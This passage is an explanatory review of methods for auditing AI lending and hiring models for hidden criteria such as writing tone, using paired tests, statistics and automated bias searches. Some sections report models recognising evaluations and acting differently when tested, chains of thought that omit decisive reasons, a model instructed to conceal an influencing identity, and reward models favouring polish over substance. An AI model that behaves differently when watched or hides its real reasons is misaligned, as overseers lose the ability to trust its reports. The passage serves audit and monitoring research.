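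A low threshold also flags legitimate predictors. Credit scores differ between racial groups, but American lenders and regulators accept their use. Sharma suggests calculating B for such accepted features and using the results as reference points when setting the threshold. This is practical, but it assumes that those features should have been accepted.

Proxies that combine several features are harder to test for because the number of possible combinations grows quickly. With twenty yes-or-no features, a combination can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it. That gives 3²⁰ − 1, or about 3.5 billion, possible combinations. If none of them were a real proxy and each had a 5 percent chance of being flagged by accident, the tester would expect about 174 million false alarms. More careful statistics can reduce that number, but there is still too little data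 to test many of the combinations. Among 10,000 applicants, the average combination would match only about three people. Predicting the trait from all the features together avoids testing each combination separately, but it does not identify which combination is responsible.

All these tests, like subgroup auditing, require someone to name the trait, so they won't flag tone if informal writers are spread evenly across every protected group. Finding an impermissible reason unrelated to any named trait requires a different kind of search. The reviewers whom Black and colleagues describe might object to tone if they saw it on a list of features, because they also ask whether a feature is relevant to creditworthiness. But the lender's list would contain only "applicant's note", which seems reasonable for a loan officer to read.

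## Paired tests that change one detail of a case

The lender can use counterfactual pairs to test whether the tone of the note affects its decisions, submitting each application once with a formal note and once with an informal one. Economists tested employers this way long before anyone tried it on language models. Because the tester creates the difference between the two versions, a consistent difference in the decisions cannot come from an unrecorded fact about the applicant.

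### Fictitious job applicants

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent nearly 5,000 invented CVs in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Half the CVs had names common among white Americans, such as Emily Walsh, and half had names common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with white names and 6.45 percent of those with Black names. A white name raised the chance of a callback about as much as eight extra years of experience.

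Earlier researchers had sent pairs of actors to interviews, but no two actors match exactly, and the actors knew the study's purpose. Using CVs avoids both problems, but signalling race through names creates others. An employer may not notice a name, or may read it as a sign of social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names from Massachusetts birth records, asked people in Chicago which race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Jerome, which many people did not recognise as Black. They also found little relation between how many callbacks a name received and the education of the mothers who had chosen it.

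Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent 83,643 applications to 108 large companies, leaving a day or two between pairs so that employers would not notice the experiment. Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost. Men and women received replies at the same rate on average because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. A loan model could likewise penalise tradespeople for informal notes and reward students for them, yet show no effect on average.

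### Counting the decisions that change

Suppose the lender's tester takes 2,500 past applications, writes a formal and an informal note for each, and gets these invented results:

| | Informal version approved | Informal version refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal version approved** | 1,276 | 224 |
| **Formal version refused** | 132 | 868 |

The model approves 60.0 percent of the formal versions and 56.3 percent of the informal ones, a gap of 3.7 points. In 2,144 pairs it makes the same decision twice, and these pairs don't show which style it prefers. The other 356 pairs are discordant. If tone had no overall effect, they would split roughly evenly, with about 178 in each direction. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

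χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (224 − 132)² / (224 + 132) = 8,464 / 356 ≈ 23.8

Here b is the number of pairs in which the model approves only the formal version, and c is the number in which it approves only the informal one. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 one time in twenty, and a value of 23.8 or more about once in a million. Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring it, which lowers the result here to 23.3.

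The gap of 3.7 points understates how many applicants are affected, since the decision changed in 14 percent of pairs. Some of these changes may come from random variation in the model's answers. To find out how many, the tester can submit identical applications twice and count the changes. If the decision also changes in 4 percent of the identical pairs, randomness probably explains only part of the 14 percent. McNemar's test cannot separate random changes from those caused by tone, because its statistic would be zero for 178 changes in each direction even if tone had caused them all.

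A test based on yes-or-no decisions can also miss an effect on the underlying judgement. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV. One model's average score for the CV fell from 72.0 to 59.5, yet it shortlisted both versions every time. If the lender's model produces scores, the tester should compare those as well, because a penalty too small to change the decision for a strong applicant could still get a borderline one rejected.

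### From employers to language models

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) reports an early Anthropic test of this kind on a language model. The researchers had a language model write 70 yes-or-no questions about decisions such as granting a visa or approving a small business loan, where "yes" was always the better result for the person concerned. They then varied the person's age, race and gender to produce 9,450 versions, and recorded how likely Claude 2.0 was to answer yes.

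Claude 2.0 treated women, non-binary people and people of other races more favourably than a white man of 60, and people over 60 less favourably. The racial effects were smaller when only a name indicated race, and the effect for Black names was not statistically significant. Telling the model that discrimination was illegal removed most of the differences, but later researchers found that bias can return when prompts include realistic context.

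Tamkin and colleagues also rewrote the questions with typos and lower-case letters and found much the same pattern. Every group got the same sloppy version, so the comparison could show only that sloppiness didn't change the effect of race, age or gender, not whether sloppiness itself affected Claude 2.0's answers. The researchers suggested writing style as a subject for later tests.

The result of a paired test can also depend on what the model is asked. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 identical CVs for men and women. The models were generally more likely to hire the women, but most proposed paying them less than the men. An auditor who asked only about hiring would have found a bias in favour of women and missed the pay gap.

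*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, June 2026) reported a much larger experiment on fourteen models. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real job postings, and the candidates in a pair differed only in their names. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, chose only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. This gap of 2.12 percentage points is almost the same as the one Kline and colleagues found among employers.

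The racial bias reversed in most later models. Of the thirteen released since 2024, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results were not significant after correcting for testing fourteen models. The other four showed no clear preference. Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender bias favoured women. Gao and colleagues consider a preference in either direction unfair.

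They suggest that newer training methods first pushed models past neutrality and later brought some of them back towards it. OpenAI's models fit this account, since GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names and the newer GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear racial preference. But the study includes only one model from 2023. Claude 2.0 also dates from that year and already favoured Black people when the prompt stated their race, so the developer may matter as much as the date. Size may also matter, since a small Llama model from 2024 had the largest preference for Black names, while a bigger Llama model released a few months later had no clear preference.

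### Rating, ranking and planted disparities

A model can appear to favour a group in one format and penalise it in another. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave fourteen models invented appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. When the models rated appeals one at a time on a five-point scale, they scored Black claimants 0.09 points higher than white claimants, and Hispanic and Asian claimants higher by slightly less. When they ranked several appeals side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions lower than white claimants. The effects were small, but an auditor who used only one format would have found bias in only one direction.

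Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested in September whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Qwen3.5-397B. For each field, they took 12 profiles and put 40 different names on each. The models rated the applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four.

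The researchers planned 36 comparisons of Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white ones, and of women's names with men's, in each format and field. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 36 tests would produce about two false positives by chance, so the researchers applied a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. No demographic difference was statistically significant after the correction, although Black names received slightly higher ratings, by 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending, about half the advantage that Lukk reported.

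A test may find no disparity because it is too insensitive. To check for this, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings and measured how much of each their analysis recovered. It recovered 0.48 of a planted 0.50 and 0.19 of a planted 0.25. It could not reliably distinguish planted disparities of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero, and the ranking penalty in Lukk's study was about that size.

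The researchers therefore collected many more hiring rankings, which let them rule out a penalty of more than 0.052 positions for Black applicants. They could not do the same for lending, where the smallest effect they could expect to detect was 0.132 positions. A lender whose model ranks applicants could not cite this study as proof that no such penalty exists.

The order of the list mattered at least as much as the names. Applicants listed first gained 0.11 positions on average. In standardised units, this was nearly twice the largest demographic effect, although the estimates were too uncertain to say it was really larger. Roy and colleagues found that four other models instead favoured CVs that came later. Two of those models usually chose the weaker of two CVs when it came second. A tester who always lists the informal application second could therefore mistake an effect of position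 for an effect of tone.

Vohra and Ravikiran also came close to reporting a bias that didn't exist. When they reworded the hiring instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than white ones. But in that part of the experiment, their procedure had put more of the Black names on weak applications. Once they compared names on the same applications, the effect of the new wording fell to 0.01 points. The same mistake could occur in the lender's test if informal notes were attached to weaker files.

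### Whether models recognise the test

An audit that is easy to recognise may show only how a model behaves when it is being tested. Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 among claimants whose appeals were identical except for names that suggested different races. The typical model split the money equally every time. When the appeals also described different situations, which made the comparison less obvious, equal splits became rare and the average gap between white and other claimants rose from $36 to $121.

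Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models often detect when they are being evaluated, and Lukk thinks this may explain the equal splits. The models may also have learned to respond carefully to prompts that resemble the bias tests in their training data. A more charitable explanation is that the models split equally because people with identical needs should get identical amounts, but this doesn't explain the gaps in the disguised version.

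In a new session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had answered earlier and asked what the request was for. They asked once with a list of possible answers that included a fairness test, and once without a list. The table shows how often the models called each kind of ranking request a test of fairness or bias.

| Applications in the request | With a list of answers | In the model's own words |
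|---|---|---|
| Identical except for names suggesting different races | 100% | 89% |
| Identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Different profiles, with names from several races | 70% | 2% |
| Different profiles, with names from one race | 74% | 5% |

Models almost always recognise the obvious test. How often they recognise the disguised one depends on the wording of the question. When given a list of answers, they chose "fairness test" for 74 percent of requests that contained no racial comparison, so the list probably suggested the answer in most of the 70 percent reported above. A model's later answer is also weak evidence of what influenced its original decision.

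The second row shows that the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings tied otherwise identical applicants with different hobbies just as consistently as those with different names. This bears on how to interpret the equal splits of money. Lukk had concluded that equal treatment was specific to race and gender, because models seldom split the money equally when the appeals gave different causes of need. But many people think the cause of someone's need is relevant to how much help they should get, whereas a hobby clearly isn't. The ranking instructions allowed ties, so the models may simply have been treating identical applications identically.

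The lender can avoid much of this problem by submitting the two versions in separate sessions, as Kline and colleagues spaced out their applications to employers. Each session then contains one ordinary application, and only the tester knows it belongs to a pair. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models about single applications without giving them a list of answers to choose from, the models never described the applications as fairness tests.

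### Why the June and September audits disagree

Gao and colleagues' June study found racial preferences in most recent models, while Vohra and Ravikiran's September study found none that remained significant after correction. Only one model, Qwen3.5-397B, was in both studies, and it favoured Black names by 1.04 points in the June study. In the September study, each model made yes-or-no hiring decisions on only 120 applications with Black names and 120 with white names, so changing one decision would move a group's rate by 0.8 points. A test that small can hardly detect a one-point gap in a single model.

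Combining the five models gave a more precise estimate, but it could hide a preference in one of them. The combined hiring gap was between 0.5 points against Black applicants and 0.2 points in their favour. If Qwen had favoured Black names by 1.04 points and the other four models had shown no preference, the combined gap would have been about 0.2 points, at the edge of that range.

The materials differed too. Gao and colleagues used about 6,000 job postings and told the model to act as a hiring manager, while Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 hiring profiles and brief, neutral instructions. A name can change a yes-or-no decision only when the case is close, and a dozen profiles may include few close cases. The studies also used different lists of names, and one list may suggest race more strongly than the other.

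The two studies differ less in their results than in their conclusions. Neither found that recent models penalise Black names in hiring, and the September ratings leaned slightly in favour of Black applicants, as the June decisions did. But both studies signalled race only through names. Lukk cites Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that models expressed positive attitudes towards African Americans but made highly negative associations when dialect alone indicated race. Someone worried about the plumber's note should be more concerned by that result than reassured by the tests of names.

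### Changing everything that depends on the trait

Swapping a name leaves the rest of the file as it was. In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva gave a formula for the more demanding comparison that Binns describes, in which a person should get the same decision as if they had been born into a different group:

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

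A is the protected trait, a is the person's actual group, X is the rest of the file, and Ŷ is the model's decision. The notation A←a′ means that the analyst sets the trait to a′ in a causal model and recalculates everything that depends on it. The two probabilities must be equal for every decision y and every other group a′.

In the lender's case, suppose an analyst believes that the formality of a note equals 60 − 20A + U, where A is 1 for members of the religious community and 0 for everyone else, and U stands for personal habits unrelated to religion. The plumber belongs to the community, and the note scores 45. The analyst first works out U, which is 45 − 60 + 20, or 5, then sets A to 0 and recalculates the formality, which comes to 65.

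If the lender approves notes that score above 50, it refuses the plumber but would have approved the same person born outside the community, so the rule is unfair under this definition. A rule based only on U would be fair, because it corrects for the 20 points the analyst attributes to religion.

*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects some critics' claim that counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity, meaning equal approval rates for each group. A rule based on U does approve equal shares of each group if U is distributed the same way in both. But a rule can approve equal shares without being counterfactually fair. Suppose half of each group has a U above 0, and a lender approves members with a U above 0 and non-members with a U below 0. The lender approves half of each group, yet every applicant would have received the opposite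 decision in the other group.

A more serious difficulty is where the 20 points come from. Another analyst might say that members write informally because many work in trades where everyone does, and might not count that as an effect of religion. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues more generally that anyone applying the definition must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge which are closest to the actual one.

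### The objection that race is not a switch

Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar, argued in 2019 that researchers misunderstand what race is when they run experiments that change a person's race and keep everything else the same. They treat race as a trait inside a person, like a blood type, that could change without changing the rest of the person's life. On her account, race is a social category, made up partly of where people live, how institutions treat them and what others expect of them. A researcher who removes all this to isolate race is left with only the signs of race, such as skin colour or a name.

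She and Lily Hu extended the argument to causal models in 2020. Drawing an arrow from sex to choice of occupation assumes that sex exists separately from the things it influences, so that an analyst can change one part of the diagram without changing how the rest works. The assumption fails if some of those things help make up the category of sex. In the lender's case, attending certain schools and writing as one's neighbours write may be part of belonging to the community. If so, the analyst would have no separate 20-point effect of religion to remove.

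One reply is that researchers who swap names are making a narrower claim. Bertrand and Mullainathan say that, strictly speaking, they measured the effect of how a name sounds. Kline and colleagues set out to change employers' perceptions, and point out that an employer influenced by an applicant's perceived race has nominally broken the Civil Rights Act. Neither experiment requires changing anyone's race. Kohler-Hausmann could answer that researchers still need an account of race to explain why a reaction to "Jamal" is racial discrimination and a reaction to an unusual hobby is not.

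Kusner and the other three researchers had defended causal models on different grounds in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), arguing that such models make the assumptions behind ideas of fairness explicit. An analyst who writes down "20 points" gives critics a definite figure to dispute. This is a good answer to people who disagree about the number, but a weaker one to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who doubt that any such number exists.

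Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, avoids the dispute by testing only whether a system's own use of certain details changed a decision. The method replaces those details with those of an advantaged group, scores the application again and compares the two scores. It needs no causal model of society and only two runs per decision.

The objection is therefore weak against a finding that changing a name changed a decision, but much stronger against the claim that a model has no racial bias because changing the name had no effect.

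### Hobbies, neighbourhoods and tone

Some irrelevant details are easier to test than race because people can change them without changing the rest of their lives. The plumber, for example, could have written "I am requesting $8,000" that same afternoon. So a tester who rewrites the note to study the effect of tone, rather than religion, doesn't need a theory of how the plumber's life would have been different.

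Field researchers have tested such details alongside protected traits. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned addresses at random and found that applicants from wealthier, whiter neighbourhoods got more callbacks. Kline and colleagues listed membership of political or academic clubs on some applications to separate the effect of an LGBTQ club from the effect of listing any club. According to J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, these memberships made no statistically significant difference.

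The same method can reveal reasons that no list of protected traits includes. In Lukk's study, models gave $469 more to claimants whose need had an external cause, such as losing a job after weak sales, than to those whose own choice had caused the problem. Claimants with a more stigmatised cause, such as drinking, got a further $691 less, but those who had taken steps to change received $795 more than those who had not. These differences are several times larger than the racial gaps. Many people judge need in the same way, but Lukk is strongly concerned about models doing so, including when they penalise claimants with stigmatised causes.

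Tone is harder to isolate than a hobby because rewriting a note can change its content. A formal version might explain more clearly why the van needs replacing, and the model might reasonably give that some weight. The risk is greater if a language model writes both versions, since it may make one applicant seem more capable without being asked. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) recommends fixing the qualifications before adding the detail under test, and using different models to write and judge the applications. The lender could also ask people who don't know the purpose of the test to check that both notes contain the same facts.

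Testing many details this way is feasible. Forty details with 2,500 pairs each would require 200,000 model runs, and if none of the details mattered, about two would still appear significant at the 5 percent threshold. The tester could retest those details on new applications. Writing the list of details is harder than testing it. Barach acknowledges that his method detects the influence of a detail only if somebody has given it that detail, and some researchers now have language models propose the details.

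## Automated search for criteria nobody listed

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole search for unlisted reasons. Its software takes a sample of applications, has one language model propose details that might sway a decision, and tests each detail on the model under study. It reports only unverbalized biases, which change the model's decisions but which the model doesn't mention in its chain of thought. On loan applications, one of the details it reported was formal writing.

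### Proposing details and writing the pairs

The study covered seven models and three tasks: approving loans, choosing software engineers to interview, and admitting students to a university. The 2,500 loan applications were short synthetic texts, each giving the applicant's name, age, job, city and finances and the purpose of the loan.

The software first groups the applications into ten clusters of similar texts and takes three from each cluster. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 applications and lists details that could influence a decision. It does not see the tested model's answers to them. For each detail, o3 writes one instruction for adding it to an application and another for removing it. A cheaper model follows these instructions to produce two versions of every application used in the test.

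For the loan task, o3 proposed 256 details, and the software discarded 65 as duplicates. Another model then judged up to 100 pairs for each remaining detail. A detail passed only if at least 75 percent of its pairs changed nothing else that was likely to affect the decision. This check removed 39 more details and left 152.

CVs were much harder to edit cleanly. The judge rejected 167 of the 257 hiring details, and 235 of 556 (42 percent) across the three tasks. To make a CV longer, the editing model added achievements. When it replaced a community college with Harvard, it sometimes turned a two-year degree into a bachelor's degree. Its "older" candidates had decades more experience than its "younger" ones. Rejecting such pairs was right, because a preference for the better-qualified candidate would have looked like a bias, but it left the rejected details untested.

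### Filtering and testing

The software next collects the tested model's answers to unaltered applications. It drops any detail the model cites as a reason in more than 30 percent of these answers, since a reason the model often gives is not hidden. In hiring, this removed years of industry experience, which the model cited in 33 percent of answers.

The model receives the paired versions in stages, starting with 200 applications. At each stage, the software drops a detail if the model cited it in more than 30 percent of the discordant pairs, then applies McNemar's test to the remaining details.

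For Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, 77 loan details remained after the first filter. Because each test could raise a false alarm, the software divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 77. The resulting threshold of about 0.00065 per detail keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent.

Checking the results repeatedly as they come in gives chance more opportunities to produce a false alarm, so the threshold for stopping early is stricter:

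α = 2(1 − Φ(z/√t))

Here t is the share of the available applications used so far, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the value that corresponds to the corrected threshold, about 3.41 in this case. Halfway through, t is 0.5 and α is about 0.0000014, so only a very clear effect ends the test. At the end, t is 1 and α is back to 0.00065. The software also stops testing a detail if, after at least 25 discordant pairs, the chance of reaching significance is below 1 percent.

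Of the 152 loan details, Gemma 3 12B cited 75 too often in its ordinary answers and 56 too often in discordant pairs. Another 17 had no significant effect. The remaining four were fluent English, formal tone and two versions of the applicant's sex.

Stopping early saved about a third of the cost. The whole study cost about $5,000. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that testing 100 details on one model with 1,000 applications would cost about $90 to $550, so the lender could afford to repeat the test for each new version of its model.

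### Spanish, fluent English and formal tone

The search reported 52 unverbalized biases across the seven models, with an average effect of 3.4 percentage points. The table shows some of them.

| Task | Version the model favoured | Model | Effect on approvals, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Formal tone | Gemma 3 12B | 3.3 |
| Loans | Formal tone | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 |
| Loans | Fluent English | Gemma 3 12B | 3.5 |
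| Loans | Fluent English | Gemma 3 27B | 4.8 |
| Loans | Fluent English | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 |
| Loans | Minority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |
| Hiring | Spanish ability | QwQ-32B | 4.0 |
| Admissions | Female applicant | QwQ-32B | 6.0 |

In one discordant pair, an applicant with an income of $197,930 and a good credit score asked Gemma 3 27B for $73,937 to pay for a vacation. The model approved the formal version of the request and described the risk as very low. It refused the casual version, in which the applicant wanted to "just relax and have some great times", and called the purpose a "significant red flag". Across all the discordant pairs for tone, it cited tone as a reason only 2.4 percent of the time.

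The same pair shows how hard it is to isolate tone. The formal version mentions a vacation for the applicant's family, which a loan officer might find more sympathetic than a desire for great times. The judge that screened the pairs was also imperfect. When one of the researchers rated 75 pairs on the same five-point scale, the judge's and researcher's ratings differed by at most one point 80 percent of the time.

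Every reported effect of sex favoured women, and every effect of race, ethnicity or religion favoured minorities. Gao and colleagues found the same direction for most recent models. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this.

The preference for Spanish might have been a preference for people who speak several languages. To check, the researchers tested four other models with Spanish, French, German and Mandarin on 200 CVs each. Spanish raised the approval rate by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German made little difference. Mandarin had an effect comparable to that of Spanish on only one model. None of these results was significant after correction, but the pattern suggests that the models were responding partly to ethnicity.

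A finding from one task may not apply to another, so the lender can't rely on someone else's hiring audit. Formal tone had no significant effect when the researchers tested it in hiring. Fluent English had a much larger effect there, 21.5 points, but 79 percent of the tested model's responses cited it, so the software did not count it as unverbalized.

Repeating the search can also change the results. In five runs of the loan task on Gemma 3 12B, the software reported an effect of sex every time, of fluent English and formal tone four times each, and of minority ethnicity twice. No two runs reported opposite preferences. All seven models date from 2025, so the effect sizes may not hold for their successors.

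### What chains of thought leave out

Claude Sonnet 4 evaluated two versions of a loan application from a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model wrote that the income was far too high for a janitor and might indicate fraud, and it refused the loan. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan.

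A reviewer who saw only the refusal would probably have accepted it, because a careful loan officer might well question that income. The fault appears only when someone compares the two versions. A plausible chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that a model ignored a forbidden trait, much as a plausible official explanation was weak evidence in the census case.

With a cut-off of 30 percent, a detail can count as "unverbalized" even if the model cited it in a quarter of the discordant pairs. The label also doesn't imply that the model was hiding anything, since Arcuschin and colleagues treat the chain of thought only as text that someone could monitor. They use a language model to check that text for citations. It agreed with human annotators on 84 of 100 samples and tended to flag citations where the annotators found none, so the check probably discarded some real unverbalized biases.

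Grok 4.1 Fast, made by xAI, mentioned demographics far more often than the other models. On unaltered university applications, it cited race in 67.5 percent of its answers, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. It guessed from one applicant's name that she belonged to an underrepresented minority and wrote that this "adds diversity value". In loan decisions, it sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant.

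The search reported only three unverbalized biases for Grok, and none in admissions. Of the 30 details it had reported for at least one other model, it excluded 10 for Grok because Grok mentioned them and 17 because they had no significant effect. So Grok's list is short partly because Grok is open about its reasons, not because it ignores race. This openness is useful because a university that objects to a preference for minorities can see that preference in the text. But the software also counts "not a factor" as a mention, so if Grok often calls ethnicity irrelevant, the software discards ethnicity and nobody checks whether it really was irrelevant.

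The discarded details include some of the largest effects in the study. In hiring, a local address raised the approval rate by 20 points and a stated willingness to learn raised it by 18, and the model cited both. A reason can be impermissible even if the model cites it, so the lender should review the discarded details along with the reported ones.

It is also easy to stop a model from mentioning a factor that influences its answers. Arcuschin and colleagues told an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to answer political questions as a radical Republican. This raised its rate of agreement with the statements by 32 points, and it cited the political identity in 48 percent of cases. When they also told it to conceal the identity, agreement rose by 39 points and it never mentioned the identity. If a lender told its model not to mention religion, religion could similarly still affect the model's decisions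 without appearing in its explanations.

Training a model to reason at length did not obviously reduce its unverbalized biases. In the loan task, QwQ-32B, which had such training, and an ordinary model built on the same base each had three. Only the ordinary model favoured formal tone, while QwQ favoured women.

### Searching classifiers

Other researchers have automated the search for patterns that text classifiers exploit. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has a language model write each candidate pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. In the lender's case, the code might check whether a note contains "u" as a separate word. Anyone can then run the code to find every text with the pattern, without using another model to judge each text.

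The software keeps a pattern if it correlates with a particular label in two separate parts of the data. This correlation doesn't show that the classifier uses the pattern. To test that, the software has a language model remove the pattern from each text while trying to preserve the meaning, then measures whether the predicted probability of the label falls.

Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The search produced ten patterns, of which BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. When the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", the odds of a contradiction were about ten times as high as otherwise. Neither classifier relied on this pattern, so testing the data alone would have wrongly suggested that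 they did.

They also applied the search to classifiers that detect abusive comments. The dataset's creators had labelled eight identity groups, but the search did not use those labels. Six of the ten patterns it found contained words for identity groups, and together they covered all eight groups except male and female. A simpler method, which picked the ten single words most closely associated with the abuse labels, found only insults.

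Ravuru and Srivastava write every pattern as code, which can count exclamation marks but cannot reliably recognise a condescending tone. They list style and topic among the things their method cannot find. In one set of preference data, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests, and they could not tell whether the data contained no such patterns or only patterns that their code could not express.

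### Searching reward models

A preference hidden in a reward model can spread to every model it helps to train. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with two answers to the same question that a reward model has scored differently. A second model proposes a reason for the difference, such as more polished wording. This feature is then added to the lower-scoring answer and removed from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes only if the lower score rises and the higher one falls.

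Further training on these results teaches the explainer to favour passing explanations over failing ones. The explainer also sees which answer the reward model preferred, whereas o3 had to guess from the applications alone. Its proposals should therefore follow the model's behaviour more closely.

Even so, only 38 to 48 percent of the trained explainers' proposals passed in both directions, depending on the reward model and the explainer. Without this training, GPT-4o's pass rate was 35 to 38 percent. Most of these explanations sounded reasonable but failed at least one of the two checks. Clumsy rewriting may have caused some of the failures.

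From 50 pairs of answers scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six preferences that might reward appearance over substance. One was for "polished prestige style", which they illustrate by changing "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%". The others were for padding, repeating the user's circumstances, adding related topics, sounding more decisive, and attaching precise-looking estimates of uncertainty.

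Although favouring polished answers is different from favouring borrowers who write formally, the screening model might have learned its standard for good writing from a reward model like this one. The lender could check this by running the paired tests on the screening model before and after the stage of training that used the reward model.

People can still find new preferences without an automated search. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (*One Bias After Another*, 2026) tested five leading reward models for known problems, such as favouring long or overconfident answers. They found that these problems persisted, and discovered that the models also favoured the styles of particular language models and were sensitive to answer order.

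Another option is to test every possible candidate. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) does this with tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. An exhaustive search needs no model to propose candidates, so it can find ones nobody would have thought of. But it becomes impractical for longer texts. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10 billion two-token answers, and the plumber's note has about a dozen words.

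### Reading reasons from internal activity

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for reasons that the model does not write down. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to translate that activity, which consists of long lists of numbers, into ordinary text. A second model tries to reconstruct the numbers from the text alone. If the reconstruction is close, the text must have captured much of the information in the numbers.

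In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model had registered that it was being evaluated but did not mention this in its output. The translations also included user traits implied by the context, such as gender or occupation.

A translation that mentioned the plumber's religion would be a warning to the lender but not proof that religion affected the decision, since a model can recognise a trait without using it. The lender would still have to change that detail and see whether the decision changed. The translation might also be wrong, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions.

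Auditors can also find clues in single neurons, the small units that make up a model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of specially trained models with those of the original versions, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. A lender that had adapted an open model to its own files could make the same comparison. However, the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

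Anthropic's production systems include monitors based on translating internal activity. But Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, which Anthropic's interpretability team published on 3 December, that such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Readings of internal activity are therefore better used to suggest candidate criteria for paired tests than to clear a model.

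According to the same update, the team is working on these tools now because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and because OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade. If models write down less of their reasoning, Arcuschin and colleagues' filters will discard fewer details. The search would then report more unverbalized biases even if the models' decisions stayed the same.

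### How open-ended the search is

The search tests only what the model proposes, and the researchers' prompt influenced those proposals. It told o3 to imagine what a "malicious or biased human" might pick up on, and to pay special attention to things that should not matter, such as protected attributes. Of the 52 resulting biases, 46 concerned sex, race, ethnicity or religion, which are already on most lists, and the other six concerned tone or language. A lender could rewrite the prompt to steer the search away from listed traits, or add details suggested by its own loan officers.

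A proposal also has to be something that a model can put into words and then edit, which rules out Wachter's nameless groups. The search would also miss the applicant's web browser unless it appeared in the files. The quality filter tends to reject details that are closely tied to legitimate ones. Age is on many legal lists, but the hiring search rejected a version of it because none of the sampled pairs separated age from experience.

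The test can easily miss small effects. With 1,600 pairs, a fifth of them discordant, and a significance threshold of 0.001, it has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 4.6 percentage points. Having the same chance of detecting a 1-point effect would take about 34,000 pairs, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the effect. At a lender that makes 100,000 decisions a year, a 1-point effect would cause about 1,000 refusals.

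The reported biases are not necessarily the largest ones either. Arcuschin and colleagues later wrote new variants for nine hiring details and tested them on Gemma 3 12B, three times each. The search had found four of these details significant, but not willingness to relocate. In all three repetitions, willingness to relocate had a larger effect than any of those four, with an effect between 2.2 and 3.1 points.

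The software tests one detail at a time and averages its effect over all applicants. If informal writing lowered the approval rate by 20 points for tradespeople, who made up a tenth of applicants, and had no effect on anyone else, the average effect would be 2 points and the search would probably miss it. Testing pairs of details would help, but 152 details form 11,476 pairs. The corrected significance threshold would fall to about 0.000004, so testing each pair would require far more data.

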